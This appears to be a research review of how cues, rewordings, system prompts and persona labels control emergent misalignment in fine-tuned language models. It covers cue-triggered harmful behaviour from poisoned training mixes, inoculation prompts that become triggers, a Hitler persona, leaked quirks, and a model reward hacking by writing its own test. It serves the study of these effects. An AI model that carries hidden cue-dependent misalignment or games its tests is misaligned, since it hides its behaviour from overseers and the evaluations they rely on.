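Small samples make the measured rate for any one rewording unreliable. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a widely used set of emergent misalignment tests that draws 100 responses to most questions but only 5 per paraphrase for questions about deception. If a rewording had a 30% chance of producing a reckless response, 5 samples would contain none 17% of the time. Domingues and colleagues used 10 samples for each open-ended prompt, partly because of the cost. At the same true rate, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

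This comparison can't distinguish stochastic switching from blending, because a single moderate character could also produce a result near 30% for every rewording. To tell them apart, the tester still needs graded scores for each wording.

### Rewordings and cues

A rewording keeps the meaning of a prompt, as when "How do I fix my roof?" becomes "What's the best way to repair my roof?" A cue is a feature that the prompt shares with one persona's training data, such as a mention of boats if the reckless adviser wrote all the answers about them. The possible outcomes make different predictions about the two kinds of change:

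| | Rewording that keeps the meaning | Adding a cue for the reckless adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Blending | One peak in the middle | The peak stays in the middle |
| Stochastic switching | Two peaks with the same heights | The heights stay the same |
| Cue-driven switching | No change, unless the rewording adds or removes a cue | Nearly all responses move to the reckless peak |
| Cue-dependent weights | Little change in the heights | The reckless peak grows and the cautious one shrinks |

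A blended adviser may still talk differently about boats and gardens, and some subjects are more dangerous than others. If a cue gradually moves a single peak in the distribution of answers towards the reckless end, the model has one character that varies with context and is not choosing between two.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's output even when the model has no second persona. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) measured this effect in Jev, a system that decides on complaints. It used total variation distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The average distance was 0.021 when Jev scored the same text twice, 0.091 between two paraphrases written for the same persona, and 0.092 between paraphrases written for different personas. These personas belonged to the people complaining, so the study didn't test whether rewording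 changes the model's own persona. But paraphrasing alone changed Jev's output over four times as much, on average, as scoring the same text again. A tester should therefore try the same rewordings on the original model and on models trained on each persona alone.

The effect of a persona can also depend on the wording around it. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tested six post-trained models that received their personas through the prompt. For Llama-3.1, most of the effect carried over to a new wording, as persona effects measured with one wording explained about 69% of the variation on new questions with another wording. Re-estimating how much each persona attribute mattered under the new wording raised this to 75%.

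### When formatting decides the behaviour

Simple sums provide a striking example of sensitivity to wording. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 about the sum 2 + 5 = 7 in 60 versions, 20 times each, and recorded how often it answered "no". For 49 of the versions, the rate was exactly 0% or 100%. These are some of the results:

| Prompt | Answered "no" |
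|---|---|
| 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |

The pooled rate is 65%, but about 90% of the variation is between versions of the question and about 10% is between samples of the same version. A few versions change the meaning, such as one that asks whether 2 + 5 ≠ 7, but "Is it true" and "Is it correct" mean the same thing here. Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which versions failed, so a tester could easily add a cue by accident when rephrasing a question.

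The sums show that wording can almost completely determine which behaviour appears, as in cue-driven switching. But the bias towards "no" that Marks and colleagues suspected in a single assistant could produce the same table, so the two behaviours need not belong to different characters.

Murray and colleagues also built an automated search for prompts that cause models to misbehave, for example by refusing harmless requests or writing unnecessary code. They reworded each of the best 45 prompts from each search 20 times and sampled each rewording 100 times. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent and fell only slightly after rewording. These failures seem less sensitive to wording than the sums, but the averages combine many prompts, so individual rewordings could still have rates near 0% or 100%.

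They traced several failures to how developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, each with its own format and purpose. Their main example was Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers published all of its training data. About 85% of the uses of "elucidate" in that data came from one coding dataset, and the model sometimes wrote code in response to formal language. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the responses used a Python algebra package. Adding LaTeX to other problems made Tülu 3 use the package 50% more often, though the model could not run the package and often made up the results.

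Experiments with the training data support a causal link. Tülu 3 learned from about 250 examples to reject questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" It then also denied some facts, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The model rejected fewer facts when Murray and colleagues removed some of these examples, or added similar questions with true premises and correct answers.

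A cue can also change the probability of a behaviour without determining it. In one part of the Tülu 3 data, 93% of the responses to two-part mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of examples with and without the phrase, and its frequency in new responses changed accordingly. They conclude that the model learns a probability of using the phrase, which fits the argument that cross-entropy training reproduces the proportions in the data. Tülu 3 also answered some simple questions with unwanted fiction about 8% of the time at temperature 1, apparently because some training examples did the same. This looks like random switching between ways of responding, but neither case involves a whole persona.

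### Harmful data mixed with harmless data

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether cues could bring out misalignment in models trained on both harmful and harmless examples. In their first dataset, every fish or seafood recipe included something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves, and every other recipe was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

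They then asked eight standard questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment, along with a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. They sampled each version 100 times at temperature 1. These are results for GPT-4o after training on 20% poisonous recipes:

| Question | Misaligned, ordinary version | Misaligned, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Inviting historical figures to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
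| Feeling bored | 0% | 8.7% |

The cue therefore affected answers to questions unrelated to recipes. The separation was less complete in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes. With the sea cue, both models became more misaligned as the share of poisonous recipes rose.

The sea versions also change the subject of the question, and advice about making money at sea might carry different risks from advice about making money in general. In their second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues left the questions alone and added a cue through the system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's message. The training data combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The system prompt asked the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table shows the average misalignment across the eight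 questions and several training runs:

| Model | Insecure code in training | No system prompt | Coding system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The coding prompt produced some misalignment even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. Other coding cues did too, including a web application template and, more weakly, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. The pattern also appeared when the harmful data was bad security advice and the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

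A uniform blend of the helpful assistant and the insecure coder doesn't fit these results, because its behaviour should depend much less on the format of the answer. Random switching between the two with fixed weights doesn't fit either. The cue must change the weights, the character or both.

Average misalignment rose with the share of insecure code, but the pattern differed on some questions. When the user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. On other questions, it appeared suddenly above a certain share. To check for noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares (20%, 50% and 90%), and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point didn't overlap.

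In a third experiment, they trained models first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without the coding prompt. With the prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, and two of the eight questions accounted for most of them. The later training had removed nearly all of the misalignment, but what remained still depended on the cue. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless samples could suppress misalignment. Their result needs a similar check, because a test without cues can make a recovery look more complete than it is.

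### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes add a cue to the training prompts on purpose. In inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Inoculation Prompting*, the cue is an instruction that asks for an undesirable trait. The developer removes it before using the model. In one demonstration, every training response was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still used English once the instruction was removed. Because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training does less to make Spanish a general habit.

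An instruction used in training to suppress a trait can become a cue for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers with several harmless system prompts, including "You are a direct, honest assistant". The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code didn't respond this way to those prompts.

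Dubiński and colleagues qualify the earlier evidence that explicitly requesting insecure code prevents emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on such requests, which said the code was for teaching. The models almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt presented the question as classroom material. In GPT-4o, that rate was only 0.3%.

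Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with a Hitler persona are especially useful for comparing blending with switching, because the name a model gives is easier to classify than how harmful it is. The training data contained 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the 90 questions asked for answers in a distinctive format. The researchers used the same format when they asked each trained model for its name 1,000 times.

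Without inoculation, the models said they were Hitler in 31% of responses. This result is hard to explain by blending, because there is no name halfway between Hitler and ChatGPT. However, 31% is an average over separately trained models, some of which may have given the name much more often than others.

Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This inoculation suppressed the persona in nine of ten models when they received no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt, those nine models said they were Hitler nearly 100% of the time. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many responses, despite its opposite meaning. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never said they were Hitler and others said so 90% of the time, even though only the random seed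 of their training runs differed.

A second inoculation prompt, used to test paraphrases, told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. The trained models never said they were Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time with the exact training prompt. Paraphrases that kept the meaning often worked, even with quite different words. But deleting just "well-known" or "20th-century" stopped the models from giving the name at all. Meaning mattered more than shared words here, whereas shared words were enough with the roleplaying prompt. A tester who tries only prompts with similar wording, or only prompts with similar meaning, may therefore miss some cues.

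### How a fixed phrase becomes a cue

A phrase can become a cue for a trait without describing it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trained models with irrelevant statements in the prompt, such as a fact about Venus. In one of their seven set-ups, the models learned to write playfully in French. When every training prompt included the same irrelevant statement, both traits disappeared in tests with no added text, because the models had learned them only in the context of that statement.

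Varying the wording during training weakened this effect. Models trained with thousands of paraphrases of an inoculation prompt usually recovered at least part of the trait they were supposed to keep. In most set-ups the unwanted trait came back as well. Irrelevant statements moderately reduced emergent misalignment in some set-ups, but made traits generalise better when the training responses were in Spanish and capitals. Each data point came from a single training run, so small differences between conditions are unreliable.

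Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) later confirmed in *Inoculation Adapters* that inoculated models respond to unintended cues. They tested system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its grammatical structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four types could bring back the unwanted trait. One of the prompts was "You are a surprising, mysterious assistant", which shares only its grammatical structure with the original prompt about an evil assistant.

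Their alternative replaces the inoculation prompt with an adapter that already produces the unwanted trait. The adapter stays attached and unchanged during the rest of training, and the developer then removes it. Since no phrase in the prompt signals the trait, the model has less opportunity to learn one as a cue. The simplest version produced no new cues in the three set-ups they tested, and an automated search for harmful prompts found none. But this version also suppressed the desired trait more than inoculation prompting did.

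Other ways of reducing the problem have had mixed results. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) used the inoculation prompt for only some training examples and a neutral prompt for the rest. On average over six set-ups, the unwanted trait then appeared less often with prompts that didn't ask for it, but it appeared more often in a set-up about poetic style. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that some of the protection remained even with the inoculation prompt present. So an inoculation prompt doesn't always become a strong trigger.

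The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they repeated the prompt in tests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written its training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate rose from 0.2% to 8.7% as the training answers became less probable under the original model, then fell slightly for the least probable ones. Answers that a model would already give under the prompt require little new learning, which may explain why training on them makes the prompt a weaker cue for misalignment. But in two comparisons with Qwen3-32B, the advantage of self-written answers was negligible.

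### Does a model need harmless examples to learn a cue?

In a mixed dataset, the contrast between harmful and harmless examples could teach a model when to use each persona. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether this contrast is necessary. Saxena trained three models only on bad medical advice and ended every training question with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The models then answered the eight standard questions, 50 times each, with and without that instruction:

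| Model | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Adding harmless medical examples without the instruction made little difference. With those examples included, the misalignment rates were 0.2–0.5% without the instruction and 11.8–21.8% with it. So the models didn't need harmless examples during fine-tuning to limit the harmful behaviour to prompts containing a cue. They had already learned to be helpful assistants in post-training, and they may have kept that persona for prompts that differed from the fine-tuning data.

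The separation was weaker for other subjects. After training on risky financial advice, the three models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the instruction and 21% to 40% with it. For dangerous sports advice, the ranges were 1% to 3% without the instruction and 9% to 26% with it. Saxena suggests that finance overlaps more with general knowledge, which makes the harmful advice harder to isolate.

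Saxena also reworded the instruction. In Qwen, the misalignment rate was 21.8% with the original wording, 11.2% with a close paraphrase and 10.0% with a vaguer one. In another experiment, the training prompts told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck". The rate was 17.5% with that instruction and 23.8% when "quacks" replaced "looks".

Saxena's results show that the wording doesn't have to match exactly. They don't establish Saxena's conclusion that the models respond to meaning instead of surface form, because every paraphrase of the first instruction still named the same two tags, and every version of the second contained the word "duck". A stronger test would express the same instruction without the distinctive words, and also use those words in an unrelated sentence.

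### Do cues only change the mixture weight?

Dubiński and colleagues describe their models as having "completely different personas" depending on cues in the prompt. If a cue fully selected a harmful persona that always gave misaligned answers, the misalignment rate would be close to 100%. Among models trained on the mixture with the most insecure code, the rate when the prompt evoked coding was 25% for GPT-4o and 43% for GPT-4.1. Even for GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code, the rate was only 65% with prompts that evoked coding, compared with 20% with other prompts.

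One explanation is that the cue raises the harmful persona's weight without bringing it to 1. The test prompts contain conflicting evidence, since a question about gender roles resembles the ordinary conversations but the Python format resembles the insecure code. An ideal model would have learned to write insecure code for nearly every coding request in training, whether such requests made up 20% or 90% of the data. But the training data don't determine the correct weight for a prompt that combines features of both datasets.

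A persona with a high weight can still produce a low misalignment rate, because the rate also depends on h, the share of that persona's answers that are misaligned. A rate of 25% could mean that a persona whose answers are all misaligned responds a quarter of the time, or that a persona with 25% misaligned answers always responds.

The Hitler experiment suggests that h can be small. With the roleplaying inoculation prompt, the models identified as Hitler almost every time, but only 13% of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The persona may have given harmless answers to most of those questions, or it may have appeared mainly when the user asked for a name. Either way, misalignment rates are a poor measure of how often a persona responds.

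With more insecure code, misalignment fell on the question about a wish even though the average rose. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which more insecure code only increases one weight shared by all questions. In that case, misalignment should have risen on every question that the harmful persona sometimes answers badly. The weight may depend on both the question and the cue, or the additional data may have changed the persona itself.

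A cue might instead move a single character towards harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. It measured how fine-tuning changed a model's activations on the training questions, averaged the change and added it to the original model's activations on unrelated questions. This produced significantly more misalignment than adding a random vector, so shifting the original model's representation of a question towards the fine-tuned context made it misaligned. However, the misalignment rate doesn't show whether the model's character changed gradually or a second persona became more likely.

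Comparing graded scores for one question with and without the cue would help separate these explanations by showing whether the harmful peak grows or moves. The responses compared would also need to be similar in length and format, because a coding cue can change both. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that measured misalignment may partly reflect such surface properties.

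## Do personas stay separate when each has its own label in training?

A developer can label each persona explicitly so that the model doesn't have to rely on cues in users' questions. The label is usually a system prompt, such as "You are the cautious adviser", that appears with every example of one persona and no example of the others. In theory, this removes the cause of random switching, but a trait trained under one label can still appear under others, especially when the training data contains no examples of normal behaviour without the label.

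### Why a label should help

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give the example of a model trained on text from Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to estimate from the text which source it is continuing, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can change that estimate. If a label names the source, the model does not need to make this estimate.

In the mixture formula, labels set each persona's weight to 0 or 1. In the boat example, they would reduce the lowest possible loss from 0.88 bits to zero, because each label would identify the adviser whose answer came next.

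A label changes only the model's input. Examples of all the personas still adjust the same weights, so training on one can affect the others. *Neeko* (2024), a role-playing system, reduced this problem by training a separate block of adapter weights for each character and choosing among the blocks based on which character the user requested.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences from 32 artificial grammars. One model saw no labels, while others saw labels on half of their training sequences. The labels substantially improved predictions when they were also present in the test. When the test had no labels, all the models had about the same average loss.

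The average concealed a cost. Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and measured how often it finished the sequence grammatically:

| Symbols supplied | Trained without labels | Trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |

The model trained with full labels was much worse at inferring the grammar from a short prompt. A model trained on labelled personas may likewise be bad at inferring which persona should answer when the label is missing, so the mix of personas in its unlabelled responses might not match the mix in the training data.

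### How goblins spread from the "Nerdy" personality

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, defined in its system prompt as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a habit rewarded under this label spread to responses without it. Reinforcement learning included a reward for the Nerdy style. OpenAI later found that in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher on this reward than other responses to the same problem.

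Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But OpenAI found that mentions without the prompt rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

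Reusing the model's outputs could then have reinforced the habit. Developers often use responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. If the reused responses were no longer paired with the Nerdy prompt, even a model that used labels perfectly would learn to mention goblins without it, so this part of the spread would come from mislabelled data.

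OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

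### Was it a blend, a rare switch or a habit?

At least three explanations could account for the word "goblin" appearing at a low rate in responses without the Nerdy label. The model might occasionally switch fully to the Nerdy persona. The default assistant might have become slightly nerdier in every response, which would be a partial blend. Or the model might have learned to use the word more often, whichever persona it is using.

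The parallel rise doesn't show whether the personas stayed separate. Suppose the Nerdy persona has a small, fixed weight w without its prompt and mentions goblins in a share g of its responses. If the default assistant never mentions them, the rate without the prompt is wg. When training doubles g, both rates double. If the factor of 78 between the two rates is accurate, w would be about 1.3%.

We would expect nearly the same result from a habit independent of persona. If training adds 0.7 to the logit of "goblin" in every context, it roughly doubles the word's odds, which for a rare word also roughly doubles its probability. A partial blend could also produce a parallel rise, but it doesn't predict any particular proportion.

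Other Nerdy traits could separate the explanations. Suppose the Nerdy persona makes a joke about pretension in 80% of its responses, and the original assistant does so in 5%. For responses without the Nerdy prompt, the predictions are:

| Explanation | Jokes in responses with goblins | Jokes in other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Rare switch to the Nerdy persona | 80% | About 6% |
| Habit independent of persona | 5% | 5% |
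| Blend one fifth of the way to Nerdy | 20% | 20% |

As in the roof example, all the samples should come from the same prompt. The comparison should count only jokes that come before the first use of the word "goblin". After that, the model may continue in a nerdier voice because the text now resembles the Nerdy persona's.

OpenAI doesn't report whether goblins appeared together with other Nerdy traits. The further increase in GPT-5.5 and the goblins in its fine-tuning data make a general habit plausible, but a model could learn both a general habit and a rare switch into the Nerdy persona. The essay *The Goblins Are the Paperclips* points out that the leak was easy to notice because anyone can search for a single noun. A slight change in tone across every response would be much harder to find, so the known cases of leakage may underrepresent blends.

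### The shared default persona

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, suggest why some labels confine a behaviour and others don't. In their account, the default persona influences a model's responses under every system prompt, and each prompt adds a local persona. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts. Training under a prompt that evokes a very different character mainly changes the local persona, so the behaviour mostly stays with that prompt.

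Zhao and colleagues motivated the idea with a small experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. When a system prompt told it to refuse such requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none. A prompt telling the original model to accept everything raised its rate only to 76.1%. Each model's default behaviour therefore partly persisted under instructions that contradicted it.

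For the main test, they trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong answers and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Each model saw only one system prompt during training. They measured how narrowly it had learned the behaviour with this formula:

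narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Narrowness is the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, excluding those that explicitly request the behaviour. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of responses under its training prompt and 10% elsewhere has a narrowness of 50 points. For brief reasoning, the relative reduction in length replaces the rate.

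Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from those with no system prompt. The greater this distance, the narrower the behaviour tended to be after training. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A developer can use this correlation to partly predict, before training, which labels will leak, but similarity between personas may not be the cause. A prompt that changes the activations more may just be easier for the model to recognise. One of the 15 prompts was a string of random text, which describes no character but still has a measurable distance from the default.

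Evidence on meaningless labels is mixed. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice with different labels and tested it on general questions. With an arbitrary session number as the label, 57.1% of responses were misaligned under the label and 48.8% under other prompts. When the label described a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. This fits the idea that a distinct character confines behaviour better than an arbitrary code. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that models respond to untrained label tokens largely because of their form. A typical random token reproduced 77–100% of one untrained label's effect on the activations, but only 12–40% of the effect of a label token that had been trained.

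Researchers also disagree about whether the default persona is special. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the difference between the default assistant and other characters lies close to the main direction along which characters vary in activation space. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, simple predictors that read activations, on one persona's preferences and tested them on another's. The probes' predictions leaned towards the default persona's preferences about as much as towards those of several other personas, and less than towards a mathematician's. This experiment therefore found little evidence that the default persona underlies all the others.

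### What the interventions add

To see where the learned behaviour depended on the label, Zhao and colleagues then replaced the trained models' activations at one layer with those of the original model. They did this either at the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, or at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same under every system prompt.

When a model had learned a behaviour narrowly, restoring the original activations at the system prompt tended to remove more of it than restoring them at the assistant's marker. The reverse tended to be true when the model had learned the behaviour broadly. For example, in a model that had learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", restoring a single middle layer at the marker reduced the hacking rate from 72% to 46%. These changes show that activations at the marker help cause the behaviour. Those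 activations might represent a default persona, but they could equally carry a habit that applies to all responses.

In another experiment, the models learned one behaviour with no system prompt and then a second behaviour under a character prompt. The first stage made the second behaviour spread more widely, even when the two were unrelated. For instance, training on goblins first reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

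The effect was larger when both stages taught the same behaviour. The second stage alone, which trained only under character prompts, produced goblins in 63.8% of responses under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. Adding the first stage raised these rates to 72.8% and 68.0%. Much of the increase under other prompts came directly from the first stage, which alone produced goblins in 46.4% of responses under those prompts. But the second stage raised that figure by more than 20 points, even though its label had confined the habit almost completely when it was the only stage.

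The 0.4% figure can also be compared with OpenAI's case. Goblins were about 160 times as frequent under the training prompt as elsewhere, while the corresponding ratio in ChatGPT was about 78. Many tests would count either result as good separation.

A more direct experiment changed the distance from the default on purpose. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and trained the model to respond under it exactly as it would with no system prompt, using ordinary web text. They then taught it each behaviour under that prompt. As controls, they trained it to imitate its own responses as an amnesiac, or used two characters unrelated to the later training:

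| First stage | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Nerdy prompt, default responses | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Nerdy prompt, amnesiac's responses | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Unrelated prompt, amnesiac's responses | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The researchers chose the first stage, so this is causal evidence that making labelled responses more like the default ones lets later behaviours spread. But distance doesn't fully explain the spread. It fell by 94% in the second row, yet goblins remained mostly confined to the label. Sycophancy also became less confined to its label after the unrelated training, which barely changed the distance.

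Alternatively, the first stage may have taught the model to ignore the label. If the model responds to the Nerdy prompt as though it were absent, later training under that prompt is much like training with no label. This would produce the same results without a hierarchy of personas.

### Giving the model examples without the label

Ordinary fine-tuning under one label does not restrict how the model behaves under others. Zhao and colleagues added such a restriction, called persona-preserving regularisation. While the model learns the new behaviour under its label, a KL penalty discourages changes to its responses when there is no system prompt. A simpler version, called replay, adds to the training data responses that the original model gave without a system prompt.

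Replay is in effect a labelled mixture of two personas, and it works well. These are the results for Qwen3-4B when the label was "You are a helpful assistant", which normally confines behaviour badly:

| Training | Goblins, with label | Goblins, other prompts | Reward hacking, with label | Reward hacking, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled behaviour only | 56.0% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
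| With KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| With replay | 62.7% | 4.0% | 85.1% | 9.2% |

Most of the other test prompts appeared in neither part of the training, so the model had learned more than how to behave without a system prompt. The same penalty made even the arbitrary session number work as a label, reducing misalignment under other prompts from 48.8% to 3.3%. Simply limiting the size of the weight changes may not have this effect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two methods that do so, low-rank adapters and weight decay, had little effect on how unsafe behaviour spread between subjects.

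Contrasting data is sometimes less effective at keeping personas separate when the label is the subject of the question. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, and the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. A KL penalty on other subjects produced a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to general questions. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the broad misalignment returned.

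The broad solution also reached a lower loss on the medical data with a smaller change to the weights. This may be because a model that is harmful only on medical questions must recognise them reliably, and each mistake raises the loss sharply. An explicit label should make such mistakes less likely. However, Saxena's models gave bad medical advice only when the prompt included a formatting instruction, even without harmless examples in training, so contrasting examples aren't always necessary.

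In reinforcement learning, the penalty had a different effect. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it write its own test and pass automatically. After standard training, the model exploited the loophole in 42–55% of responses, depending on the system prompt. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the training prompt, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. The penalty therefore prevented the model from learning the exploit, rather than confining it to a label. They suggest this happened because the model rarely tried the exploit and so rarely received a reward for it.

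### What labelled and unlabelled training can show about blending

A model trained with persona labels can also be tested without them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. In half of the stories, someone told the character not to do something. One type of character responded by talking about bees and the other by talking about crows, so each character's manner served as a label for its quirk. A second dataset swapped the quirks between the two types.

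In ordinary chats, the assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10%, although the two types were equally common in training. A system prompt asking for a dismissive persona reversed the preference, so the model had learned both associations. Without a label, it seems to have favored the characters that resembled the default assistant rather than mixing the two types equally. To find out whether it switched to a dismissive persona in the 10%, a tester would have to check whether those responses were also dismissive in other ways.

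Another experiment used a character who was sarcastic, wrote in lists and ended replies in French. As system prompts specified more of these features, the character's quirk generally became more common and the ordinary helpful character's quirk less common. Because each quirk was either present or absent, this gradual change in rates could come from either an intermediate character or changing odds of switching between the two characters.

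When each persona has its own label in training, the model should ideally behave only as the persona whose label it is given. If it gives moderate advice under the reckless adviser's label, and no training example with that label is moderate, the personas have probably interfered with each other. If the responses stay separate, the model can write as either adviser, but this doesn't show what it would do when it has to choose between them. A model trained without labels should ideally switch between personas. If it gives moderate responses instead, it could be failing to keep the personas apart or failing to select one.

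Training two copies of a model on the same responses, one with labels and one without, would distinguish these causes. If only the unlabelled copy gives moderate advice, the model can keep the advisers apart, and the blend comes from the missing label. If both copies give moderate advice, the personas interfere even when labels identify them. Higuchi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for grammars. For personas, the test would also need graded scores from repeated samples of each prompt.

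## What does an activation halfway between two personas mean?

Researchers can also look for blending in a model's activations. Suppose they average the activations over text by the cautious adviser, and separately over text by the reckless one. This gives two points in activation space. If the activation on a new prompt lies halfway between them, the model may be about to write as a moderately careful adviser, or it may be equally likely to write as either of the original two.

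Position alone doesn't show whether an activation halfway between two personas is a blend, because a single, well-established character can also be in the middle. *The Assistant Axis* measured where the default assistant fell on the ten directions along which a large set of characters varied most. The assistant was near one extreme of the main direction, but on the other nine it was between 27% and 50% of the way from the nearer extreme to the other.

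### Straight and curved paths

The difference between an intermediate output and a mixture is easier to see with numbers than with personas. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the curve. The researchers then took activations for a curve centred on 300 and moved them halfway towards those for a curve centred on 700. Both curves had a standard deviation of 100.

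A true intermediate between the distributions centred on 300 and 700 would be centred on 500 with the same standard deviation as both. An even mixture would also average 500, but it would have two peaks and a standard deviation of about 224. Pushing the activations in a straight line produced predictions centred on 500 but much too wide for a true intermediate, though that width alone doesn't show that they were a mixture. Pushing along a curved path, through the activations for distributions centred between 300 and 700, kept the predictions much closer to the right width.

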